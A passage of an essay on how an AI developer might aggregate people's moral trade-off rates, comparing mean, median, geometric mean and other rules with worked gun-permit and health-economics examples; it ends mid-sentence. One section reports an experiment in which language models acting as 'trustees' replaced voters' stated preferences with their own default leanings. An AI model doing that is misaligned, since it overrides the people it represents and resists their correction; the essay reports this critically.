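### Reasoning that a fitted model misses

Keswani, Conitzer and colleagues (2025), in *Can AI Model the Complexities of Human Moral Decision-Making?*, interviewed 20 Americans about the kidney decisions and asked them to explain their reasons. Half used thresholds or otherwise treated a feature in a way that a simple weight cannot represent. One gave a patient with children a stronger claim than a patient without, but gave no additional weight to a second child. Others counted dependents only if the children, or the patient, were young.

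The model above gives every additional child the same weight, whatever else is true of the patient. If it were fitted to the choices of the participant who considers only whether a patient has children, the estimated rate would fall between the high value of the first child and the zero value of the second. The participant would not use that rate in any decision. A more flexible model could predict the choices better, but it would no longer produce a single exchange rate that a developer could average with other people's.

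Many participants said that weighing features was close to how they decided, but they could say only which features mattered more, not by how much. Six expressed uncertainty about their judgements. Four changed their minds during the interview about whether a feature mattered, including one who had at first dismissed the patient's working hours. Twenty people are too few to show how common any of this is, and people's explanations of their choices are not always accurate. Still, the interviews give reason to doubt that people have trade-off ratios in mind that are precise to two decimal places.

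### People who refuse to trade

Some people, when asked at what rate they would trade one value for another, say that no rate exists. Tetlock (2000), in *Coping with trade-offs*, describes the expectation that people in free-market societies, who can't always get what they want, should make trade-offs almost automatically, but psychologists have found exceptions. A *protected value* is a good that someone says they would not give up for any amount of another, and a *taboo trade-off* is a comparison that sets such a good against money or convenience. People who regard a trade-off as taboo often find the question offensive, so giving them longer to think of a number won't help.

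Refusals to make trade-offs are common in health surveys. *Why People Refuse to Make Tradeoffs in Person Tradeoff Elicitations* (Damschroder, Roberts and colleagues, 2007) distinguishes two kinds. Some people insist that curing 100 patients of a mild condition is as good as curing 100 of a serious one. Others say that curing even millions of mild cases would not equal curing the 100 serious ones. In the survey behind *Who should receive treatment?*, 63 of 261 respondents (24%) were unwilling to trade in any of the scenarios.

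Refusals are often hard to identify. *Rationale, conceptual issues, and resultant protocol* explains that people who say two groups have an equal claim may sincerely believe it, be protesting against the question, have misunderstood it or want to finish quickly. Some surveys avoid the problem by not allowing that answer. In the study of distributive preferences mentioned earlier, the questioning paused when anyone chose the programme with the smaller health gain, and the respondent could reconsider or leave. The average therefore excluded the unusual views of those who left.

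Suppose that one of the forty in the gun-permit example refuses to trade and says that the state may not delay a single buyer, however many deaths that would prevent. If an analyst records this literally as a rate of zero, the geometric mean also becomes zero and the system rejects all three bills, whatever the other 99 people think. If instead one of the sixty says that no number of people delayed could outweigh a death, recording that rate as infinite makes both the arithmetic and geometric means infinite, so the system approves every bill. The same thing can happen in health research, where *Rescaling quality of life values from discrete choice experiments* warns that the average includes infinite values if some respondents do not fit the standard model of choice.

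The median stays at 1,000,000 in both cases, but a different decision could change it. Suppose 25 of the sixty were refusers, and the survey recorded 1,000,000 for them only because its form allowed no higher answer. The analyst could leave their answers alone, enter a larger number, enter infinity or drop those 25 people.

| Coding of the 25 refusers | Median | Arithmetic mean | Geometric mean |
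|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000,000 | 1,000,000 (A, B and C) | 600,400 (A and B) | about 63,100 (A) |
| 10,000,000 | 1,000,000 (A, B and C) | 2,850,400 (A, B and C) | about 112,200 (A) |
| Infinite | 1,000,000 (A, B and C) | infinite (A, B and C) | infinite (A, B and C) |
| Dropped | 1,000 (none) | 467,200 (A and B) | about 25,100 (none) |

The letters show which bills the system approves. Dropping the people who refused leaves 35 high answers and 40 low ones, so the median falls to a low answer even though nobody has changed their mind.

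Dropping people who refuse a trade-off avoids inventing numbers for them, and it does no harm if the same proportion of each camp refuses, because all three averages then stay the same. There is no reason to expect equal refusal rates on abortion and guns. If one side tends to say "never" while the other tends to accept some trade-off, dropping refusers removes people from one side only, and they may be the people with the strongest convictions. With refusals coded as infinite, a single refuser can make either mean infinite, whatever everyone else answers. A developer could also report refusals separately and decline to average when there are many, but the system would then have no rate for the issues that divide people most.

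Rates inferred from behaviour don't show refusals to trade at all. Someone may say that no convenience could justify any risk to human life, and then drive to work instead of taking a slower, safer train. An economist can still use that choice to calculate a rate at which he trades risk for convenience. It is a moral question whether the rate reveals what he values or shows him falling short of it, and anyone who treats the rate as a measure of his values has assumed the former.

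### Raw opinions, considered opinions and interests

If many people have no settled rate, researchers can help them form one before measuring it. *Deliberative polling*, which the political scientist James Fishkin developed in the 1980s, does this with a random sample of citizens. The organisers survey the participants, give them balanced briefing materials, have them discuss the issue in small groups and let them question competing experts. They then survey the participants again to find out what the public would think if it had the time and resources to consider the issue properly.

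Opinions often change during deliberation. *DeliberationBench* (Hewitt, Kroner Dale and de Font-Reaulx, 2026) used data from four large American polls of this kind and found that the gap between the average Democrat and the average Republican narrowed by 0.31 points on a ten-point scale. The paper defends the method on the grounds that people can accept the process without first agreeing on which way opinions should move. That is an advantage over having a developer pick the rate. But the paper acknowledges that one group may move more than the other, which would shift the average toward the view of the group that moved less. In the gun-permit example, the median falls to 1,000 if 11 of the 60 are persuaded and none of the 40 are. The result would depend heavily on who wrote the briefing materials.

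Polarisation also falls more on complex policy matters than on symbolic issues tied to people's identities. Waiting periods are probably partly the first kind of issue, and abortion mostly the second. It is also not obvious that the considered rate belongs to the population, because only a few hundred people hold it after a weekend of discussion, and the millions who will live with the system have never held it.

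Talking to a chatbot would be a cheaper substitute for deliberative polling. Hewitt and colleagues had 4,088 Americans discuss 65 proposals with one of six language models, and the average opinion on each proposal tended to shift in the same direction as it had in the deliberative polls. The spread of opinions had shrunk in the polls, but it did not shrink after the chatbot discussions and may have grown slightly.

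A developer could go further and replace people's preferences with a judgement of what would be good for them. Political theorists draw a similar distinction between a *delegate*, who votes as constituents would, and a *trustee*, who votes for what he thinks best. Edmund Burke told the voters of Bristol in 1774 that a representative betrays them if he sacrifices his judgement to their opinion.

Fulay, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *From Delegates to Trustees*, tested language models in both roles. They had a model write biographies of 100 fictional American voters. Models acting as delegates predicted how each voter would vote on various policies. Models acting as trustees estimated how much each voter would benefit from a "yes" and from a "no", and voted for the option with the higher total. In one version that total was

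$$U = \alpha\,u_{\text{short}} + (1-\alpha)\,u_{\text{long}}$$

where $u_{\text{short}}$ and $u_{\text{long}}$ are the estimated short-term and long-term benefits, and a lower $\alpha$ puts more weight on the long term.

With most of the weight on the long term, support for limiting carbon emissions rose from 75% under the delegates to nearly 100% under the trustees, in line with expert consensus. On questions without such a consensus, the trustees moved towards the model's default position, which is the answer it gave when it had no voter to represent. Support for more immigration, for example, rose from 59% to 92%. The defaults on these questions leaned liberal, and the votes of Republican and low-income profiles shifted most.

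Because the voters were fictional, the experiment cannot show what would have been good for any real person, but it does show how easily a model's own leanings can enter its estimate of someone else's interests. A real voter can correct a delegate by saying how she would vote, but a trustee can always answer the same objection by saying that she has misjudged her own interests.

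## Choosing between the mean, the median and other rules

### Which way up to write the rate

The gun-permit survey asked how many people the state may delay in order to prevent one death. It could just as well have asked how many deaths a waiting period must prevent for every million people it delays. The sixty who would delay 1,000,000 people to prevent one death would then answer 1, and the forty who would delay only 1,000 would answer 1,000. Nobody has changed their mind, but the arithmetic mean is now

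$$\frac{60 \times 1 + 40 \times 1{,}000}{100} = 400.6$$

deaths per million people delayed. That is one death for about every 2,500 people, whereas averaging the original answers gave 600,400. Statisticians call the new figure the *harmonic mean* of the original answers.

The two figures differ so much because large numbers dominate an arithmetic mean. When the question is about people per death, the sixty give the large numbers, and the result is about 60% of their answer. When it is about deaths per million people, the forty give the large numbers and pull the result towards their answer. Even one person can change the result greatly. If 99 people said 1,000 and one said 1,000,000, the arithmetic mean would be 10,990, about eleven times what nearly everyone wants. If the question were about deaths per million people, and 99 people would delay 1,000,000 but one would delay only 1,000, that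 one person would bring the rate down to about 91,000.

Inverting the question does not affect the geometric mean, because it only changes the sign of each logarithm. It doesn't affect the median here either, because reversing the order of the answers leaves the same ones in the middle. The table shows what each method implies for a bill that delays 100,000 people for each death it prevents.

| Rule | People delayed per death prevented | Decision on the bill |
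|---|---|---|
| Median | 1,000,000 | approve |
| Arithmetic mean | 600,400 | approve |
| Geometric mean | about 63,100 | reject |
| Arithmetic mean of the inverted rates | about 2,500 | reject |

A developer who uses the arithmetic mean therefore settles this bill by wording the question, perhaps without noticing.

*What if 0 is not equal to 0?* (Jakubczyk, 2022) gives a more everyday example. A family has 18 days of holiday to divide between the seaside and the mountains. The daughter wants 12 days at the seaside and 6 in the mountains, and the son wants the reverse. The parents calculate that the daughter wants to spend 50% as long in the mountains as at the seaside, and the son 200%. They average the two figures to get 125%, and book 8 days at the seaside and 10 in the mountains. The son does better only because the parents divided by seaside days, and dividing by mountain days would have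 favoured the daughter.

A gun owner has no reason to accept people per death as the natural way to state the rate just because regulators usually speak of the cost per life saved. That convention happens to give the other camp's answers more influence.

Another possible solution is to average shares instead of ratios. If the parents average the days themselves, they get nine and nine whichever place they list first. In *Settling the Score*, Elkind, Greger and colleagues (2024) study a similar problem in which each resident of a town proposes how to divide its budget. They find that averaging the proposals does better on their fairness conditions than any other rule they consider.

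That works for budgets and holidays because every proposal is in dollars or days, but deaths and delays have no common unit. Suppose the hundred people each divide 100 points between preventing one death and sparing one person a delay, in proportion to how much each matters to them. The average division implies a rate of about 2,500 people per death. If they instead divide the points between preventing one death and sparing 100,000 people a delay, the average implies about 122,000 people per death. Averaging shares makes the direction irrelevant, but whether the bill passes now depends on the choice of unit.

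### Why the median is majority rule

Let $c$ be the number of people a bill delays for each death it prevents, and let $r_i$ be the largest number that person $i$ would accept. Person $i$ supports the bill if $r_i \ge c$. If the number of people $n$ is odd, the median $m$ is the value in position $(n+1)/2$ when the $r_i$ are sorted.

If $m \ge c$, the person in the middle supports the bill, and so does everyone with a higher answer. That makes at least $(n+1)/2$ people, which is more than half. If $m < c$, the person in the middle and everyone with a lower answer oppose it, and they are again more than half. A system that uses the median therefore approves exactly the bills that would win a majority vote. With an even number of people, this still holds unless $c$ falls between the two middle answers, in which case the vote is a tie.

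Choosing the median is equivalent to holding a referendum on every possible bill. When the population consists of two camps, the median is the larger camp's answer, even though the word "middle" suggests a compromise.

The Victorian scientist Francis Galton favored the median. *Life and Letters of Francis Galton* describes his 1907 paper "One Vote, One Value", which considered juries setting damages and committees deciding how much money to grant. He wanted each member to have equal authority, and he recommended the median because a majority would reject any other figure as too low or too high. The biography's chapter on *Statistical Investigations* quotes his objection that the average gives voting power to "cranks" in proportion to their "crankiness".

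This argument works well for juries, where an absurdly large figure probably reflects poor judgement, but it is less convincing for guns or abortion, where each camp may regard the other's sincere answers as cranky. Galton's argument about majorities avoids this problem because it does not depend on who the cranks are.

People could also vote on the rate itself. The median wins such a vote if everyone's preferences are *single-peaked*, meaning each person has a favourite rate and likes other rates less the further they lie from it on either side. Suppose the median is 50,000 and someone proposes 20,000 instead. Everyone whose favourite is 50,000 or higher prefers the median, and they are a majority. By the same reasoning, the median beats any higher proposal. It is therefore what voting theorists call a *Condorcet winner*, an option that beats every other one head to head. *Rules for Choosing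 Societal Tradeoffs* (Conitzer, Freeman and colleagues, 2016) cites this result as a reason to find the median compelling.

Preferences are not always single-peaked. A man might favour a high rate because he thinks strict rules save lives, but prefer a low rate to a middle one because he thinks a middle rate would annoy buyers without saving anyone. Suppose one neighbour ranks the rates low, middle, high, and another ranks them middle, high, low. Two of the three prefer low to middle, two prefer middle to high, and two prefer high to low, so there is no Condorcet winner. The median of their favourites is the middle rate, although two of them would rather have the low one.

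### Exaggerated answers

When preferences are single-peaked, nobody gains by misreporting a single rate to a system that takes the median. A woman whose preferred rate is above the median cannot raise the median by reporting a higher rate, because hers is already above it. She can move the median only by reporting a rate below it, which pulls the result away from what she wants.

Conitzer and colleagues warned in 2015 that the arithmetic mean gives people an incentive to report extreme numbers. In the gun-permit example, one of the sixty can raise the mean from 600,400 to 1,590,400 by answering 100,000,000. That is enough to approve bill C, which delays 800,000 people for each death prevented. The forty can do little to offset this, because even if they all answered zero, the mean would fall by only 400.

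Inverting the question reverses this advantage. If one of the forty demands that a waiting period prevent one death for every person delayed, the rate falls from about 2,500 people per death to 96. The wording therefore determines both which camp has more to gain from lying and which has more influence when everyone is honest.

With the geometric mean, both camps have the same opportunity to exaggerate. One person who answers 100,000,000 instead of 1,000,000 raises it from about 63,100 to 66,100, and one who answers 10 instead of 1,000 lowers it by the same factor. A coordinated camp can change it much more. If all sixty multiply their answers by ten, it rises to about 251,000 and bill B passes. A developer can limit this by capping the answers, but then has to choose the cap.

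The median resists exaggeration, but Conitzer and colleagues point out that someone can still shift it by taking part under several names, which matters most when two camps are nearly equal in size.

### Three goods and three medians

An AI system has to compare many goods, and the rates at which it trades them off have to be consistent with each other. If clearing an acre of forest is as bad as using 200 gallons of gasoline, and each gallon is as bad as two bags of trash, then clearing the acre ought to be as bad as 400 bags. In their 2015 paper, Conitzer and colleagues showed that taking the median of each rate can produce inconsistent rates even when every voter's own rates are consistent.

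| | Gallons of gasoline as bad as clearing an acre | Bags of trash as bad as a gallon | Bags of trash as bad as clearing an acre |
|---|---|---|---|
| Voter 1 | 100 | 2 | 200 |
| Voter 2 | 300 | 1 | 300 |
| Voter 3 | 200 | 3 | 600 |
| Median | 200 | 2 | 300 |

In each voter's row, the first number times the second equals the third, but this isn't true of the last row, where the first two numbers, 200 and 2, multiply to 400.

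Such a contradiction means that whoever chooses how to compare two harms can determine whether a project is approved. Suppose a project would clear one acre but keep 350 bags of trash out of landfill. At the direct rate, the acre is as bad as 300 bags, so the project does more good than harm. If the system instead compares both with gasoline, the acre is as bad as 400 bags, and the project does more harm than good.

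Yes-or-no questions can cause similar problems. *Numerical Judgment Aggregation* (Smits, 2025) describes a paradox from legal scholarship in which one person accepts only claim $p$, another accepts only claim $q$, and a third accepts both. A majority accepts each claim, but a majority also rejects the statement that both are true.

Arithmetic means don't solve the problem. In the example they are 200, 2 and about 367, and the first two again multiply to 400. The geometric means are about 182, 1.82 and 330, and here the first two do multiply to the third, allowing for rounding. The geometric means of consistent answers are always consistent, because multiplying rates adds their logarithms, and the average of the sums equals the sum of the averages.

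Medians can contradict one another only if the population holds at least three different sets of views. If there are two camps of unequal size, and everyone within a camp agrees on every rate, all the medians come from the larger camp and are as consistent as its members are. Where opinion is most sharply divided, the median may therefore produce consistent rates even though the smaller camp's answers have no effect on any of them.

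### Splitting a good into parts

A developer also has to decide how finely to divide the goods. Gasoline contributes to global warming and makes a country dependent on others for energy. In a hypothetical example from Conitzer and colleagues, everyone agrees that one unit of gasoline contributes one unit to each problem, and three voters compare these harms with units of landfill trash.

| | Global warming | Energy dependence | Gasoline as a whole |
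|---|---|---|---|
| Voter 1 | 2 | 1 | 3 |
| Voter 2 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Voter 3 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Median | 1 | 1 | 3 |

If the developer asks about gasoline as a whole, the median is 3. Asking about the two harms separately gives a median of 1 for each, for a total of 2. Conitzer and colleagues conclude that whoever decides how to break an activity down can significantly influence the outcome.

On a contested policy, taking the median of each harm separately can hide a harm that everyone recognises. Suppose everyone in a population thinks a waiting period harms each gun buyer by 10 units. A third of them object only to the lost time, a third only to the loss of freedom, and a third only to the time without a means of self-defence. Two-thirds of the people therefore report zero for each harm, so all three medians are zero, and a system that added the medians would treat the delay as harmless. An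 opponent of waiting periods would want the survey to ask about the delay as a whole, while a supporter might well prefer it to ask about each harm separately.

The arithmetic mean avoids this problem because the average of a sum always equals the sum of the averages. In the gasoline example, the arithmetic mean is about 2.67 either way. The geometric mean is about 2.62 for gasoline as a whole, but the geometric means of the two harms add up to about 2.52.

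The arithmetic mean handles addition correctly and the geometric mean handles multiplication. If a formula calculates each rate only from people's answers on that rate, it can do both only by copying one person's answers and ignoring everyone else's. This is because a formula that gets every sum right must be a weighted average, and a weighted average gets every product right only if one person has all the weight.

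### The logarithmic rule

Conitzer and colleagues tried in 2016 to keep the median for two goods and repair the contradictions among three or more. They treat consistency as compulsory, and look for the consistent set of rates that departs least from what people reported. A *distance-based rule* chooses the rates $t$ that minimise

$$\sum_i \sum_{(a,b)} \left| g(t^{ab}) - g(t_i^{ab}) \right|$$

where $t_i^{ab}$ is voter $i$'s rate between goods $a$ and $b$, $t^{ab}$ is the rate for society, and $g$ is an increasing function that determines how to measure distance. With only two goods, every such rule gives the median. Moving away from the median in either direction takes the rate further from more than half of the voters, which costs more than it saves.

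The simplest version leaves the numbers as they are, with $g(x) = x$. For the three voters above, it keeps the medians of 200 gallons and 300 bags for an acre of forest, and lowers the rate between gasoline and trash from 2 to 1.5. It changes that rate because the numbers there are small, so even a large proportional change adds only a small penalty.

This makes the result depend on the units. If the survey measures forest in units 10,000 times smaller, the forest rates become the small numbers, and the rule adjusts one of them instead. The rate between gasoline and trash goes back to 2, even though nobody's views have changed and the new unit applies only to forest. Inverting the forest rates has the same effect.

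Conitzer and colleagues therefore require *independence of choice of units* and *independence of edge directions*, the second of which means that it must not matter which way up someone writes a rate. Both hold if $g$ is the logarithm. A change of units multiplies the voter's rate and society's rate by the same constant $k$, which cancels:

$$|\log(kx) - \log(ky)| = |\log x - \log y|$$

Inverting both rates only changes the sign inside the absolute value bars. The *logarithmic rule* measures proportional disagreement, so doubling a voter's rate counts the same whether it was 2 or 200.

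They also prove that no other distance-based rule works if a change of units must leave the distance on every single comparison unchanged. That condition requires $g(kx) - g(x)$ to be the same for every $x$. Setting $g(1)$ to zero, which doesn't affect the result, turns this into $g(kx) = g(k) + g(x)$. Among functions that always increase or always decrease, only logarithms satisfy this equation.

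Such a clean result is unusual in voting theory, where attractive conditions are often incompatible. But the rule does not always select a single set of rates. In the example with three voters, the medians are inconsistent by a factor of 4/3, and the total distance is the same whether one lowers the first rate to 150 gallons, lowers the second to 1.5 bags, raises the third to 400 bags, or spreads the correction among them.

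In an example from Zhang and colleagues, two of three voters say that gasoline is twice as bad as trash, and the third says that it is half as bad. The medians make gasoline twice as bad as trash and trash four times as bad as deforestation, but gasoline only twice as bad as deforestation. Zhang and colleagues present a solution in which gasoline is half as bad as trash, which contradicts the majority. Another solution ties with it on total distance, but keeps gasoline at twice as bad as trash and makes it eight times as bad as deforestation. A computer program may return one of these solutions without reporting the other.

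In larger populations with scattered answers, ties probably cover a much narrower range. But the rule does not guarantee that the majority prevails on each pair of goods, and Conitzer and colleagues report a case in which its solution matches none of the medians. They also leave open whether voters could gain by misreporting their rates when the rule is used to reconcile several goods.

The geometric mean is also independent of units and direction, and if each voter's trade-offs are consistent with one another, the averaged trade-offs are too. It minimises the sum of the squares of the same logarithmic distances, and squaring gives distant answers more influence. If voter 2 had said that clearing an acre was as bad as 30,000 gallons instead of 300, the median would still be 200, but the geometric mean would rise from about 182 to 843.

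Conitzer and colleagues also give distance-based rules a statistical defence. Unlike the argument from majority rule, it assumes that there is a "correct" set of rates and that each vote is a noisy observation of it. Each rule then gives the most likely correct rates under some assumption about the noise. The logarithmic rule fits errors whose probability falls off exponentially with their logarithmic distance from the truth, while the geometric mean fits errors that follow a bell curve on the logarithmic scale. This is a sensible way to choose a formula for estimating the weight of an ox, but on gun control it would mean treating at least one camp's convictions as measurement error. Neither kind of noise would normally produce two separate clusters of answers, either.

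### Averages in health economics

Health economists have averaged people's trade-offs for decades, and the results affect how public money is spent. Many health services compare treatments by *quality-adjusted life years* (QALYs), which multiply each year of life by a value for the patient's state of health. Full health has a value of 1, death is 0, and states that people consider worse than death have negative values. A widely used questionnaire, the EQ-5D, describes states of health by mobility, self-care, usual activities, pain and anxiety. Members of the public value these states through time trade-offs.

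These surveys need one value for each state. Devlin, Shah and Buckingham (2017), in *What is the Normative Basis for Selecting the Measure of ‘Average’ Preferences*, found that researchers typically used the arithmetic mean but rarely considered why. At the time, the National Institute for Health and Care Excellence, which advises the health service in England, relied on means of about 3,000 people's answers to make decisions. The practice seems to continue, since *EQ-5D-5L value set for Norway* checks its estimates against means, with an adjustment for answers at the bottom of the scale.

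When 443 people in the UK valued one fairly serious state of ill health, the mean was 0.38, the median was 0.50 and the most common answer was 1.00. A small group pulled the mean down by answering −1, the lowest value the survey allowed. A hypothetical treatment that costs £100,000 and gives a patient ten years of full health instead of ten years in that state would gain 6.2 QALYs at about £16,100 each using the mean, or 5 QALYs at £20,000 each using the median. A health service that pays up to £18,000 per QALY would therefore fund the treatment if it used the mean and refuse it if it used the median.

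Switching to the median would cause different problems. In the same study, the states with only slight problems walking, only slight pain, and only slight anxiety each had a median value of 1, the same as full health. A treatment that only relieved slight pain would therefore have no value, however much life some respondents would have given up to be rid of it. The median works like majority rule here, because if most people would give up no time for relief, it stays at 1 regardless of how much time the others would give up.

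The choice matters just as much for the value of a statistical life. Devlin and colleagues describe a 1985 British survey in which the answers to one question had a mean of £1.43 million and a median of £500,000. The researchers admitted that using the mean would let a minority who valued safety very highly impose their valuation on "an unwilling majority", and suggested that efficiency might have to give way to democracy.

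A serious argument for the mean is that multiplying it by the number of people affected gives the total they would pay for a safety measure. If that total exceeds the cost, those who gain could in principle compensate those who lose. This is also why the rate should be expressed as money per life, not lives per unit of money, which answers the objection about inverting it. But the 1985 researchers thought it virtually impossible to identify the people who valued safety most, so nobody could arrange the compensation. Devlin and colleagues add that the argument doesn't clearly apply to health-state values, which are used to compare treatments within a fixed budget. It doesn't apply to the gun survey either, because the hundred people were not offering to pay for anything.

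The values of health states also depend on a reference point. Jakubczyk imagines that Rachel considers the worst possible state of health twice as great a loss as death, while Ross holds the mirror-image view that death is twice as great a loss as the worst state. On the standard scale, however, Rachel's value for the worst state is −1 and Ross's is 0.5. The mean is −0.25, and a negative value means that the state is worse than death, which is Rachel's view. The losses relative to death are 2 and 0.5, which average 1.25, as in the holiday example.

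Jakubczyk proposes rescaling each person's values before averaging so that everyone's greatest possible loss is the same size. Averaged this way, Rachel's and Ross's values make death and the worst state equally bad. Applied to Polish data, the method raised the value of the worst state from −0.41 to −0.25, so curing severe illness counts for somewhat less relative to prolonging life. The rescaling looks purely technical, but it would favor patients who need their lives prolonged over those who need a severe illness cured.

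### What impartiality settles

Researchers disagree even about which average treats people equally. *A survey of population-based utility scores for cervical cancer prevention* describes the median as treating every valuation equally, as in a vote, and the mean as showing how strongly the group feels. Devlin and colleagues say that the mean counts everyone, at least in one sense, and that the median considers only the average person's preferences. They also deny that the median respects the majority, because half the people have a higher value. But the other half have a lower one, so neither half has the majority it would need to change the result by voting.

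Part of this dispute is about what "equal" means. The median gives each person one vote on whether the rate should be higher or lower, while the arithmetic mean gives each person's number the same weight in the sum, so a person with an extreme number has more effect on the result. All the averages discussed here satisfy anonymity, meaning that the result stays the same if two people swap answers, so anonymity is not a reason to choose one over another.

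Procedural neutrality also requires a method to treat positions alike, and this is where independence of direction matters. Suppose that fifty people say 1,000,000 and fifty say 1,000. If a rule treats people alike and ignores both the units and the direction of the rate, only one number is possible. Inverting every answer and then multiplying it by $1{,}000{,}000 \times 1{,}000$ turns each high answer into a low one and each low answer into a high one. The set of answers is the same as before, so the result $f$ must also be the same:

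$$f = \frac{1{,}000{,}000 \times 1{,}000}{f}, \qquad f = \sqrt{1{,}000{,}000 \times 1{,}000} \approx 31{,}600$$

The geometric mean gives this number. The arithmetic mean gives 500,500, and so does the median if it is set halfway between the two middle answers, as is usual. That figure favours the high camp only because its numbers are larger. A developer who uses the median can correct this by taking the geometric midpoint of the two middle answers instead, or by treating the case as a tie.

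For an evenly split population, then, impartiality determines the rate. With 51 high answers and 49 low ones, it no longer does. The median jumps to 1,000,000, while the geometric mean rises only to about 33,900. Both treat people alike, and neither depends on units or direction. They differ on whether to consider only which side of a proposed rate each person is on, or also how far away the person's answer is. (The size of an answer is not a measure of how much the issue matters to the person.)

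| Rule | Unaffected by inverting the rate | Consistent across three goods | Unaffected by splitting a good | Follows the majority on a single rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic mean | no | no | yes | no |
| Median of each pair | yes, except in some ties | no | no | yes |
| Geometric mean | yes | yes | no | no |
| Logarithmic rule | yes | yes | no | yes, with only two goods |

A coherent system must be consistent across goods, though fairness between camps does not require it. Without that consistency, the system can reach opposite verdicts on the same facts. It is less clear whether splitting a good into parts should affect the result, since asking about the parts may help people notice drawbacks they had overlooked. Following the majority is a political principle that many people accept for elections but would not accept for every question about the rights of a minority.

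Devlin and colleagues suggest that researchers publish values calculated in several ways, show how the answers are distributed, and let whoever is responsible for the policy decide. They also mention a study of healthcare priorities in which researchers found a few strongly opposed viewpoints and warned against both averaging and majority rule in such cases. An AI developer could also publish several values, but its system can apply only one rate at a time. The bill that delays 100,000 people per death prevented is acceptable at the median rate but not at the geometric mean, so a developer who has met every requirement of impartiality still has to choose between them.

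## Deciding how much strength of conviction counts

An exchange rate compares goods within one person's values, and it doesn't reveal how much that person cares compared with anyone else. Take two men who both say that the state may delay 1,000 people to prevent one death. One has campaigned against waiting periods for twenty years, and the other had never thought about them before the survey. Each man's answer is a ratio:

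$$r_i = \frac{d_i}{p_i}$$

Here $d_i$ is the weight person $i$ gives to preventing one death, and $p_i$ is the weight he gives to sparing one person the delay. The campaigner's two weights might both be fifty times the other man's, but the factor of fifty cancels out, so the survey records 1,000 for each man.

No average of these ratios can recover the strength of conviction they leave out. Among a hundred answers, an indifferent person's 1,000,000 adds 10,000 to the arithmetic mean, while the campaigner's 1,000 adds 10. The arithmetic mean therefore gives extra weight to extreme numbers rather than strong convictions, and the median gives extra weight to neither. Psychologists similarly distinguish between how extreme an attitude is and how important it is to the person who holds it (Cavaillé, Chen and Van der Straeten, 2024, *Who cares?*). A developer who wants to count *intensity*, meaning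 how much an issue matters to someone, has to ask about it separately and then decide how to compare one person's intensity with another's.

### Intense minorities and mild majorities

The usual reason for counting intensity is that a majority can get its way on something it hardly cares about. *Voting Squared* gives the example of a town voting on whether to spend tax money on a park. Many elderly people and families with young children would benefit greatly, but a bare majority mildly prefers not to spend the money. The majority can block the park even if the minority would gain more from it than the majority would lose.

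The American political scientist Robert Dahl called this the problem of intensity in *A Preface to Democratic Theory* (1956). *Democracy and Intensity of Preferences* (Casella and Sanchez, 2017) summarises his view that a minority with strong feelings ought to win against a majority that hardly cares, provided that both descriptions are true. Dahl saw no realistic way to arrange this, partly because nobody can observe intensity directly. According to Wikisum's *Dahl*, a set of graduate students' notes on the book, he concluded that no constitutional or procedural rule could solve the problem, and that minorities are protected mainly by values that most citizens share. An AI's aggregation rule is also a procedural rule, so his conclusion would apply to it.

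Kendall and Carey (1968), in *The "Intensity" Problem and Democratic Theory*, illustrate the problem with two couples deciding how to spend the evening. Three of the four don't much care, but Mr. Smith is tired and badly wants to sit and chat. Letting him have his way seems fair and likely to keep the peace. But Kendall and Carey reject the idea that intense preferences should win just because they are intense. They also doubt that polls asking people how strongly they agree can measure intensity in a politically useful way. The other three can see that Mr. Smith is tired, whereas a pollster surveying strangers has only their word for how strongly they feel.

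One could also count everyone equally, however strongly they feel, and hope that the problem is rare. Kendall and Carey quote Henry Mayo, another democratic theorist, who conceded that it would offend common sense for a lukewarm bare majority to overrule almost as many passionate dissenters. He thought this would hardly ever happen, except perhaps with alienated or permanent minorities. That exception is a large one on guns and abortion, because the same people may well lose every time.

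### What adding intensities requires

In 1955 the economist John Harsanyi gave the best-known argument for adding together the intensities of people's preferences. It starts by using gambles to measure intensity within one person. Suppose a woman likes having no waiting period best, a short one less and a long one least. If she would be equally happy with the short one for certain or a coin toss between the other two, the short one lies halfway between them on her scale. It has a utility of 0.5 if the long one is set at 0 and no waiting period at 1.

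Harsanyi assumed that each person's preferences over gambles satisfy standard conditions of consistency, that society's preferences do too, and that society is indifferent between two options whenever everyone in it is. He proved that society's utility must then be a weighted sum of individual utilities:

$$W = \sum_i a_i u_i + \text{constant}$$

The reason is roughly that, if society must be indifferent between two options whenever everyone is, $W$ can depend only on the $u_i$. The utility of a gamble is the average of its possible outcomes' utilities, weighted by their probabilities, and $W$ can follow this rule for all gambles only if it is a weighted sum of the $u_i$.

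The theorem does not fix the weights $a_i$, however. Running the woman's scale from 0 to 10 instead of 0 to 1 would describe the same choices, but it would multiply her influence on the sum by ten unless her weight fell to match. Suppose that a waiting period gives each of sixty supporters 1 unit of utility and takes $k$ units from each of forty opponents. The total is $60 - 40k$, so the rule does more good than harm only if $k$ is below 1.5. Nobody can infer $k$ from the choices these people make for themselves, because $k$ compares one person's utility with another's. Some critics also doubt that gambles measure how much people care, since a person may turn down a gamble merely because she dislikes risk.

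Sen (1970), in *Interpersonal Aggregation and Partial Comparability*, noted that earlier economists had treated people's welfare as either fully comparable or not comparable at all, and he worked out the degrees of comparability in between. In his example, Nero enjoyed himself while Rome burned, and we can judge that the other Romans lost more than Nero gained without an exact comparison. Applied to the waiting period, Sen's approach would let a developer assume only a range for $k$ and reach a verdict only if it holds for every value in the range. If $k$ is between 2 and 5, the rule does more harm than good, and if it is between 0.5 and 1.2, the rule does more good. If $k$ can only be narrowed to between 1 and 3, the approach gives no verdict, which may often happen with contested issues.

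Refusing to compare people also creates problems. Arrow's theorem shows, roughly, that no way of combining rankings of three or more options satisfies a short list of reasonable conditions. Blackorby and Bossert (2004) argue in *Interpersonal comparisons of well-being* that the most promising way around this result is to use more information than rankings, including comparisons of well-being between people. People also make rough comparisons in ordinary life, as when someone on a bus gives up a seat to a person who looks more tired. Douglas Morgan, who raised several philosophical objections to Dahl's book, found it peculiar that Dahl was so perplexed about the basis for such judgements.

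If a developer asks people how strongly they feel and takes their answers at face value, the side that exaggerates more gains an advantage. Suppose that, on a scale from 0 to 10, the sixty supporters say 3 and the forty opponents say 8. Adding the answers gives 180 in favour and 320 against. If the supporters all say 10 instead, they win by 600 to 320. If the opponents then do the same, the totals are 600 and 400, and each person's view has equal weight again, as it would with one vote each.

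### A hundred points each

Giving everyone the same total to spread over several issues limits this kind of exaggeration, because claiming to care more about one issue means claiming to care less about others. Suppose the hundred people in the gun-permit survey each have 100 points. The sixty who support a waiting period give it 10 points each, and the forty who oppose it give it 40. The developer can add the points, or use *quadratic voting*, in which the number of votes a person casts on an issue is the square root of the points spent there. The quadratic totals are

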